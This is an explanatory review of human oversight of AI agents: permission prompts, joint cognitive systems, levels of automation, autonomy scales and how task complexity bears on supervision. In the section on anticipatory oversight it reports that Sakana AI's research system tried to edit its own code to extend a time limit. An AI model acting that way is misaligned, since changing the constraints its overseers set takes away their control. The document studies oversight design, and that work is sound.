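# Human-AI teams and task complexity: how much human oversight a task needs

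## What is a joint cognitive system, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means supervising an AI system so that someone notices and corrects its failures. One familiar form is the permission prompt, where an AI agent stops before an action that could do harm and waits for a person to approve it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as files, code or websites. For example, a programmer tells a coding agent to free some disk space. A few minutes later, the screen shows a command that would delete the folder "old_results", with a choice to allow or refuse, and the programmer clicks "allow".

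The command could not run without that click. Whether the click made a mistaken deletion less likely depends on how well the programmer understood what the folder held, whether other parts of the project still read from it, and why the agent chose it. When OpenAI announced an "agent mode" for ChatGPT in 2025, it assured users that they would always be in control, since "ChatGPT requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Passi and Singh (2026) quote and dispute that promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, pointing out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

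### The pair as the unit of study

Researchers studied people and machines together long before there were AI agents. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators misunderstood what was happening inside the plant, and existing theories of safety could not explain how trained people had become so confused. The engineers and psychologists who took up the problem included Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who named the new field cognitive systems engineering in 1983. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their 1983 paper, defines a cognitive system as one that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and change its actions. A person is a cognitive system, and so are some machines. A person and a machine working on the same problem form another cognitive system, called a joint cognitive system.

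Hollnagel and Woods add that the operator has a mental model of the machine, while the machine's design contains an image of the operator, and that the designer has to make this image fit the real user. The design of the permission prompt assumes an operator who reads the command, understands it and then decides.

In 1985 Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, applied the idea of a joint cognitive system to machines that give advice. He imagined a computer consultant of the kind AI developers were then building. The machine controls which data it gets, the user supplies the data, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The builders judge the machine by how often its solutions are right. Woods noticed that this design leaves the user with two jobs, supplying data and filtering out bad solutions, and gives almost no help with the filtering. The user is also responsible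 for the outcome, but in practice can only accept or reject the solution. Woods feared a double bind in which some users would find grounds to reject every solution and others would never override the machine because the consequences of a wrong override would be too serious for them.

He quotes an account from chip design that will be familiar to anyone who has taken over a half-finished job from an agent. A layout program would place nearly everything but leave five wires for the engineer to finish. The engineer did not know why the program had put things where it had, and so had to rethink the whole problem.

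Woods also proposed treating the person and the machine as one system and judging it by whether the two together do better than either could alone. A better machine or a more skilled person does not guarantee this. In the models Woods cites, an automated monitor raises alerts that a person confirms or dismisses. The pair can do better or worse than the monitor alone, depending largely on how readily the monitor raises alerts and how busy the person is.

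Suppose the coding agent proposes 100 commands, five of which would do damage. If a programmer approves all 100, the same five harmful commands run as if the agent had worked alone, and the review only adds delay. If the programmer catches four of the five but wrongly refuses ten sound commands, only one harmful command runs, but there are ten needless delays. Woods suggests describing this kind of filtering with signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, which separates two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. A programmer who has just lost a folder will probably refuse more often, and so catch more bad commands and block more good ones. This changes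 the programmer's criterion without improving their sensitivity.

### Human-AI teams

Much of the later research calls these pairs teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) starts from the usual definition of a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that work interdependently towards a shared goal, with complementary abilities. The interdependence is supposed to distinguish a team from a person using a tool.

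What a machine needs in order to be a teammate is a question with a fairly stable answer. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two requirements: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, a method for designing robots that work with people, use three:

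- Observability: each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to the others.
- Predictability: each party acts regularly enough that the others can rely on it when they plan their own actions.
- Directability: each party can direct the others and take direction from them.

All three apply in both directions, and Johnson and colleagues warn against maximising them, because too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. The permission prompt only partly meets this standard. It lets the programmer block one action and shows the text of one command, but it doesn't show what the agent will do next.

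Aviation has a long record of observability failures. In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) describe flight automation that compensates for ice on a wing without giving the crew any sign. The pilots learn of the trouble only when the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, so they take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues also argue that human teamwork rests on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue common goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. They judged that no automation existing or in prospect in 2004 could fully enter such an agreement. Today's agents can discuss a goal in plain language and announce a plan, which makes them easier to observe. This gain is smaller than it looks because, as Passi and Singh note, a model's explanation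 of its own steps is often incomplete, or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Some researchers, of whom the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is the best known, reject the word "teammate" altogether. In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that computers are not legally or morally responsible participants, so the word blurs who must answer for a failure. He also thinks it leads designers to copy people when they could use what computers do better. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its camera view to the operator in text messages, when a photograph would have given more detail faster. Finally, he says the word raises false hopes, and he quotes the statement that "robots fail as teammates" from Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who had studied how people respond socially to machines.

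The research literature gives Shneiderman some indirect support, because the label "team" covers very different things. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers and found five types of team. In one study, a person and an AI system check faces at the door of a restricted building; in another, two people and an AI system fly a reconnaissance mission. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) draws on their review to observe that nearly half of this research concerns an assistant, where one person works with one AI system and always starts the action. We may therefore learn little about one such team from a finding about another. Bruni et al., who build human-machine systems, consider the debate over "tool" and "teammate" unproductive and suggest "sidekick". For oversight, the choice of word matters less than Shneiderman's point about responsibility, which applies whatever the machine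 is called.

### In, on and above the loop

The other common set of terms describes the person's role in the process. A person is in the loop when the process cannot go ahead without their contribution, such as an approval. A person is on the loop when the process runs by itself while they watch and can stop or change it. A person is above the loop when they set goals and limits in advance and do not intervene in individual actions.

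In practice, people use these phrases loosely. "In the loop" can refer to someone who labels training examples for a learning system or to a manager who could in theory override an automated hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose replacing the spatial picture with a causal distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is in the loop, no output appears without their contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. If the person is on the loop, the output appears anyway, and they can only prevent, modify or override it. This role is corrective, and Baum and Laux compare it to a switch. On older scales of automation, which rank arrangements by how much authority the machine has, these are adjacent levels: at one, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next, it acts unless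 the human vetoes in time. For Baum and Laux, the person's role changes in kind between those two levels.

They divide corrective roles by timing. A person may watch in real time and intervene before an output takes effect, or review logs later and change how the system behaves in future. A person may also set constraints and permissions beforehand and revise them with experience. They call this anticipatory oversight, and it corresponds to standing above the loop. In their example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes if the car needs the driver's confirmation to make them. A driver who can override the route the car picks is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but someone could still adjust the sensitivity of the brakes in advance.

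The same person can hold all these positions at once. The programmer may have to approve deletions, may watch other commands as they run, ready to stop the agent, and may have restricted the agent to a single directory before it started. Baum and Laux think the anticipatory mode may remain workable for agents that act too fast, or on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. But it needs limits that the agent cannot change. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, and when experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

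### When an approval is not oversight

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is prepared for the role and in a position to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI system creates. A programmer who clicks "allow" on every prompt without reading does not meet this definition, because the click removes no risk even though the process requires it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

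Baum and Laux see the same contrast in European law. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", a restriction that, as worded, depends only on whether a human was present in the chain. The EU's AI Act requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems, so a clerk who signs everything would not meet its standard, though that might be enough under the data protection regulation.

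They go further and hold that oversight is always a corrective role, never a constitutive one. A programmer who reads each command and refuses the bad ones seems to be a counterexample, but they reply that this person has two roles, as a working part of the process and as its supervisor. The roles can conflict, because taking part makes the programmer more familiar with the system but less able to view it critically. Separating the roles may not be necessary. The practical claim holds without it, because whether the system waits for a click depends on its design, while whether the click stops any errors depends on the person.

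Their argument is also in tension with the older idea of the joint cognitive system. Woods wanted person and machine closely coupled, with the machine helping the person to reason. Baum and Laux observe that a person may come to rely on a system so heavily in their thinking that they could not have formed the same judgment without it. A clinician who has long worked with an automated warning system in intensive care may learn to see danger as the system represents it. This may well improve the pair's ordinary work, but it makes the clinician a weaker check on the system, because a check has to be at least partly independent of what it checks.

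### Four conditions of effective oversight

Passi and Singh, drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, name four things an overseer needs: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. In the case of the deleted folder, the programmer has to know the system's limits, for instance that an agent can misread a request or lose track of an earlier instruction. The programmer also has to see what the agent is doing, including the assumptions and intermediate steps behind the command. Control means being able to change the agent's course by forbidding some actions, restricting its access to files or requiring confirmation. Finally, the programmer has to intervene before the folder is gone or while a backup still exists.

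Timely intervention depends on control, knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected the other two. They say this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Logging everything does not supply such an account. When researchers gave five cooperating agents a short geography question about the birthplaces of US presidents, the agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking the answer step by step would have had to read 7,230 words.

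A person can meet all four conditions and still not check the AI's work. Faas and colleagues count attention and motivation among the requirements of oversight. They followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but their complaint suggests that overseers also need a reason to keep checking, which the four conditions leave out.

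Meeting the conditions for every action would also defeat the purpose of having an agent. A programmer who investigated each command as carefully as the deletion deserved would save little work by using one. But if the programmer sees too little, the approval is only a formality. Passi and Singh therefore see the main design problem as deciding which actions should wait for a person and which the agent may carry out alone.

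## How have researchers divided work between people and machines?

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call this kind of decision function allocation. For each job in a system, a designer settles whether a person or a machine will do it. The best-known early guide is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint its 11 statements, which compare people with the machines of the time:

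| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| detecting faint light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine tasks |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
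| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgment | |

Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. In a bank, the machine would do the arithmetic for a loan and the loan officer would decide whether to lend. Fitts and his nine co-authors were more cautious. They warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and added that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might matter too. Their caution was justified, since AI systems now recognise patterns, recall relevant facts and reason from examples to general rules. Much of the left-hand column therefore no longer determines who should do a job.

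In 1987, the psychologist James Reason pointed out the deeper problem that a machine should do any task someone can describe exactly, which leaves the rest to a person's "ill-defined flexibility". On this reading, people do whatever engineers have not yet managed to automate.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory because it is simple, applies to almost any machine, and captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better. More detailed models tend to be narrow. One, for timing the messages that a car shows its driver, needs a numerical estimate of the driver's workload based on age, speed and the curve of the road. But de Winter and Dodou also say that the theory's purpose is to explain allocations that designers have already made. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because the designer of a new system needs help deciding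 how to allocate the work.

### Ten levels between manual and automatic

Fitts's list gives each job wholly to one side. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten ways of sharing it. Six of them, in shortened form, are:

- Level 1: the computer offers no help.
- Level 4: the computer suggests one course of action.
- Level 5: it carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
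- Level 6: it gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
- Level 7: it acts, then informs the human.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the human.

A designer can use this scale to decide how much authority to give the machine. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) observe that such levels usually differ in who contributes first and in what happens by default. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to Baum and Laux's gate and switch. Suppose an AI system drafts a bank's loan decision letters. At level 5, each letter goes out only when a loan officer approves it. At level 6, it goes out at five o'clock unless she objects. If she is ill one day, the bank sends no letters at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

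The ten levels mostly cover choosing and carrying out an action. They leave out much of the earlier work of collecting facts and interpreting them.

### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, extended the scale to cover the earlier work. They split a task into four stages, modelled on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and almost manual at the next. For the loan system, the range might look like this:

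| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The officer requests each document | The system collects accounts and credit records |
| Analysing it | The system works out the figures the officer asks for | The system turns everything into one risk score |
| Choosing an action | The system lists the possible decisions | The system drafts a single decision |
| Carrying it out | The officer sends the letter and releases the money | The system does both |

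Parasuraman and colleagues choose the level of automation for each stage by first considering four probable effects on the operator: mental workload, situation awareness (the person's grasp of what is going on), complacency and loss of skill. Designers propose a level, assess these effects, and adjust it. They then apply secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, and how easily the parts of the system fit together.

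Suppose the bank first proposes high automation for the first three stages and low automation for the last, so that the system drafts a decision and the officer signs it. This reduces her workload, but she no longer reads the accounts and may not notice that a restaurant's one good month came from selling its ovens. If most drafts are sound, she may also stop looking for bad ones. A new officer who has never assessed an application from the beginning may lack the skill to find them. The bank could respond by reducing automation at the third stage, so that the system sets out the options with the evidence for each and the officer chooses.

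The secondary criteria might then divide the work further. If the risk score is unreliable for businesses with no trading history, the officer should analyse those applications herself. The system can send reminders about missing forms on its own, because a mistaken reminder would do almost no harm, whereas a mistaken refusal could close a business.

The officer who signs every letter has full control over the outcome, but everything she knows about the applicant has come through the system. Wilson and colleagues trace this distinction between control and information to the early automation research, and think the phrase "in the loop" obscures it. A designer who keeps a person at the last stage therefore still has to decide what that person will see of the first two stages.

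### Levels that change during the work

In adaptive automation, the division of work between people and machines changes with the situation. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of the research for the military, gives the example of a system in American fighter aircraft. The pilot flies until the system detects an imminent collision with the ground and there is no time left for a human decision, and then the system takes over the controls.

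Besides responding to emergencies, a system can change level at set intervals, when the operator's performance drops, when physiological measurements suggest overload, or when a model of the operator predicts trouble. The change can increase or reduce automation. Researchers have inserted periods of manual work into automated tasks to keep people engaged and preserve their skills. The loan system could do the same by regularly giving the officer an application without a draft.

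Some researchers reserve "adaptive" for systems that set their own level of automation and use "adaptable" for those where the operator sets it. Operators who choose the level can anticipate the change and prepare for it. Adaptable automation has generally done better on workload, performance and preference in studies comparing the two, though the National Academies stress that there are few such studies. Its weakness is that people may be too busy to change the level when they most need to.

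Letting the system decide solves that problem but can create another. If the loan system does more on its own whenever the queue grows, it sends the most unreviewed letters on the days when the officer has the least time to notice mistakes. A partial remedy is what researchers call a playbook, a set of prepared routines the operator picks from. The officer could agree beforehand on a "busy day" routine that automates reminders and renewals but leaves refusals to her. She then chooses the level of automation once instead of for each case. In experiments with operators of uncrewed vehicles, playbooks reduced workload, even in conditions the routines weren't designed for.

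### The objection to substitution

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption, shared by all these models, that a designer can move a piece of work from a person to a machine and know what remains. In the title, they mock lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

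*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which Woods co-wrote, develops the same criticism. A household robot that does a chore "on its own" gives its owner the new jobs of setting goals, watching progress and stepping in. Similarly, once the loan system gathers the documents, the officer has to notice what it missed. To do that, she must know how it searches, which she didn't need to know when she collected the papers herself. Her workload may not fall either. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", which says that organisations use each improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. A bank that saves an hour per application may give each officer more applications.

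They also criticize measuring autonomy on a single scale, because the word covers both self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do without help, and self-directedness, which is how free it is to act without outside control. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, and under-use it when they give it less. NASA under-used the early Mars rovers because it feared an expensive failure and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail. A designer cannot tell from a single number which of these mistakes they are making.

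In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board also supported Bradshaw and colleagues' view, advising the Department of Defense to stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. The task force wrote that a mission consists of many functions that change and overlap, and that each can have a different division of work at a given moment.

Some of this criticism applies more to the 1978 scale than to the 2000 model. Parasuraman and colleagues already give each stage its own level of automation, and they write in their abstract that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They use their primary criteria to try to predict those changes. Researchers still dispute whether a designer can predict them from the level of automation or has to study the particular work.

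### Designing for interdependence

In coactive design, a method from Johnson and colleagues, designers break a particular task into steps and list the abilities each step requires. For each ability, they ask which person or machine could provide it, how reliably, and how the other party could help. Johnson and colleagues call the dependence hard when the performer cannot manage alone, and soft when the performer could manage but help would make the result faster or more reliable.

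Fitts's approach assigns the reading of a company's accounts to the AI system as soon as it reads them better than the officer does. In a coactive analysis, the designer would also consider how the officer could help. The system can read the accounts alone, but the officer may know that a local factory has just closed, which makes last year's sales a poor guide to next year's. This soft dependence leads to specific design requirements. The system has to show which assumptions about future sales matter to its score, early enough for her to correct them, and then recalculate the score with her corrections. These requirements apply the earlier ones, that each party be observable, predictable and directable, to the design of a screen for one step of one task.

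The method takes much more work than picking a level of automation, and a team has to repeat that work when the task changes. De Winter and Dodou criticize approaches built on complementarity more broadly, because they don't provide an explicit answer on whether to automate a function and researchers can't easily test them. This criticism applies more to Dekker and Woods's general question than to coactive design, which produces concrete requirements. Even with those requirements, someone still has to decide whether the officer's help is worth her time.

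### Do levels predict performance?

The human factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley answered the critics in 2018. According to the National Academies' summary, they argued that the levels give the vague term "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning and let researchers study the effects of automation systematically. They rejected the charge that the levels fix the division of work, because the levels can change over time. They also argued that designers must make the decisions the levels describe, whatever name they use for them.

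In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), pilots performed a simulated mission under different degrees of automation. They responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but they controlled the weapon release than when the mission was fully automated. Across many studies, higher automation tends to improve routine performance but make it harder for people to take over after a failure. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) proposes combining stage and level into a single "degree of automation" and describing its effects as a trade-off. He thinks this answers some of Kaber's doubts about how useful the levels are to designers.

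Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, doubt that this evidence applies to complex workplaces. They question the model's predictive value and describe the frameworks as "abstractions suffering a crisis of confidence". This is a serious objection, because most experiments in the field use simulated tasks with a limited number of parts, while power plant operators deal with hundreds of connected ones. The level of automation probably does predict the direction of some effects, such as a loss of awareness when a machine takes over a whole function. That doesn't mean a designer can use it to predict how well a particular reviewer will catch errors in a particular job.

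### Scales for AI agents

Language-model agents have brought a new round of scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and grade it by the role left to the user:

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
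| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan, or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Give feedback, pause the work, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is blocked or reaches a consequential action | Approve, refuse, supply a password |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Read the logs, or switch the agent off |

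Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the agent's model and tools the same at each level. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages. At level 3, the agent asks what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it picks a casual format with bullet points and asks the user to approve it with a yes or no. To answer the level 3 question, the user has to say something about their purpose, but an approval at level 4 takes one click and may tell the agent very little.

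The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions an agent can take. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and a narrow range of actions.

They propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment, and review the certificate when either changes. To find the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user. If its success rate fell below a chosen threshold, they would allow approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. The least user involvement it needed to pass would determine its level. This test does not fully separate autonomy from capability,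 because the same agent with a better model would probably need less help and so score as more autonomous, even if its design stayed the same.

Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to single scales also applies here. A coding agent that needs approval to delete files but searches them freely is at level 4 for deletion and level 5 for search. A certificate that states only the highest level would hide this difference, so a list of levels by function would be more informative.

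Other scales grade different things. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses levels from 0 to 5, much like those for self-driving cars. At level 3, the agent may decide when to hand control back to a human. This is adaptive automation triggered by the system, and it depends on how well the agent recognises the cases it cannot handle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, includes an older one that describes the AI's role. It ranks an AI "consultant" below an AI "collaborator" because a consultant contributes only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale the order is reversed because the roles describe the user, and a user who is only consulted does less than one who collaborates. So two companies could use the same word for quite different amounts of oversight.

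The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts Feng's five levels and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. This is a sensible default, but it starts from a level that has already been chosen.

Feng and colleagues' suggestions for choosing a level can conflict. They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise, because a mistake by an unsupervised agent could have serious consequences. They also think level 5 might be justified where the information is so complex that the user cannot follow it and would introduce errors by taking part. A change to hospital software that calculates drug doses could fit both descriptions.

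## What makes a task complex, and does complexity call for more oversight or less?

The hospital software fits both of Feng and colleagues' descriptions because a mistake in it could be fatal and because few people can follow how it works. "Complex" can refer to either problem, or simply to the amount of work involved, and the case for oversight depends on which one the speaker means. Three tasks that a company might give to an AI system help to keep these meanings apart:

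- A refund: a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. An AI agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy and pays back any amount up to $200.
- A loan refusal: an AI system reads a restaurant's accounts and drafts a letter turning down its application for a loan.
- A code migration: a company's billing program relies on an old version of a software library, which is a package of ready-made code. A coding agent moves the program to the new version, which means editing 60 files.

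### Parts, connections and change

Robert Wood, in *Task complexity* (1986), gave a definition that researchers still use. (He is not the David Woods of cognitive systems engineering.) He describes a task by its products, the acts someone must perform to make them, and the information cues that person must use along the way. From these he derives three dimensions of complexity. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, adopt them to help organisations decide how to use AI:

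- Component complexity is the number and variety of steps in the task and of the sources of information it draws on.
- Coordinative complexity is the extent to which the steps depend on one another, for example because they must happen in a certain order.
- Dynamic complexity comes from changes in the world during the task, which force whoever is doing it to keep watch and adapt.

The refund is simple on all three. The agent takes about four steps in a fixed order, and little is likely to change in the minute they take. The loan assessment involves more information, and the pieces have to be weighed together, since a high rent matters less if sales are growing.

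A software migration that covers 60 files is still simple if the agent only has to replace the same line in each. It becomes complex when the files depend on each other. For instance, renaming a field in the file that stores customers' addresses may break the file that calculates sales tax. If colleagues keep changing the program during the migration, the task is also dynamically complex.

In 1988 Donald J. Campbell looked instead at how a task's methods relate to its goals. In his typology, a task is more complex if there are several ways to do it, if it has several goals, if these conflict, or if nobody can be sure that a given method will achieve a given goal. The loan decision has all four features. The bank wants to avoid bad debts and also to lend to sound businesses, but a stricter standard reduces bad debts and turns away some restaurants that would have repaid. Two competent loan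 officers may disagree about the same restaurant, so someone reviewing the system's draft may have no agreed right answer to compare it with.

### Complexity as human time

Wood proposed indexes for scoring tasks on his dimensions, but researchers who test AI agents mostly use a simpler measure, the time a skilled person would need. The best-known version is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

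If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 10 hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised will usually care more about the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish it because measuring it would take many more tasks and the result would depend heavily on the choice of method.

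The length of the tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a person, has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this length at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, growing about tenfold in a year.

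The trend is more reliable than any single figure. The confidence interval around Cotra's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because long tasks are expensive to time. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal notes that the times in the November set are mostly estimates too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

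Researchers can also rate the complexity of the user's request, as Anthropic does in its study of people working with its coding agent. This works for tasks that nobody has timed, but the rating depends on what the rater considers complex.

### Four properties that come apart

The time a person needs for a task measures how hard it is for a person to do. Anyone deciding how closely to supervise an AI system also needs to know how often the system gets the task wrong, how hard the result is to check, and what is at stake.

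A difficult sudoku might take an hour to solve, but checking the solution takes only a minute or two, because each row, column and box has to contain every digit from 1 to 9. Other results can't be checked so quickly. If an AI system reports that a photograph of a march shows 412 people, the obvious way to check is to count them again. If it reports that nothing in a 300-page contract lets the landlord raise the rent, a reviewer has to read the whole contract to confirm that one sentence.

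A task's difficulty for people is a rough guide to its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Tasks of similar length also vary widely in how hard they are for AI. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

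An easy task can have high stakes. Copying an account number into a payment form takes seconds, but one wrong digit can send a family's house deposit to a stranger.

For the three example tasks, plausible values might be:

| | Refund up to $200 | Loan refusal | 60-file migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the AI system is wrong | Rarely, unless customers lie to it | Hard to know, because the bank never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid | Rarely in one file, often somewhere in the 60 |
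| How hard it is for a person to do | A few minutes | An hour or two for an experienced officer | Several days |
| How hard the result is to check | A few minutes | About as hard as assessing the application afresh | Automated tests find some errors; reading every edit takes hours |
| Stakes | $200 at most for each case | A sound business may close | Low until release, then possibly a wrong bill for every customer |

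The entry on errors in the migration follows from arithmetic. If the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake in each file, and the mistakes are independent, it has about a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 files.

The properties are separate, but some of them tend to rise together. AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. When METR added tasks that call for judgement, its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Similarly, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none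 met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

The size of this gap is uncertain. Faisal cites calculations by the writer Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimates that at an 80% success rate, the time horizon for real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give figures 33 and 41 times higher. Naam's estimates depend on how each company records success, but they show a gap in the same direction as METR's and Epoch's results. AI systems do best on work that is easy to check, so reviewers are likely to face the most errors in work where errors are hardest to see.

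### Four proposed rules

Researchers and practitioners have proposed several ways to decide how much oversight a task needs. Four of them would lead to these arrangements:

| Rule | Refund up to $200 | Loan refusal | 60-file migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use more human judgement as complexity and uncertainty rise | Automate it | The officer decides, with the system's help | A person makes the uncertain design decisions |
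| Go by stakes and reversibility | Automate it below the limit | The officer decides | The agent works freely on a copy, and a person approves the release |
| Approve plans and results, not steps | A manager approves the policy and samples payments | The bank approves the lending criteria, and the officer reviews the finished assessment | A programmer approves the plan, can interrupt, and reviews the finished change |
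| Delegate only what someone can oversee | Delegate it | Delegate it only if the bank can find wrong refusals | Delegate it in pieces that someone can review |

### More complexity, more human judgement

The engineer Missy Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, offers a detailed version of the first rule. She starts from three kinds of behaviour described by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen and adds expertise as a fourth. Her examples come mostly from flying:

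- Skill is practised, almost automatic control, such as holding an aircraft's heading and height. It is the best candidate for automation if the sensors are reliable.
- Rule-based behaviour means recognising which procedure applies and following it, as when an engine light comes on and the pilot consults the manual. It is a possible candidate if the rules are well established and tested.
- Knowledge-based behaviour means using a mental model to form a plan when the situation is ambiguous. In 2009 the captain of a US Airways flight had to decide whether to try for a nearby airport or land in the Hudson River. Here automation can help to organise and filter information.
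- Expertise comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many failures has more of it than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. Cummings thought human reasoning superior here, with automation in a supporting role.

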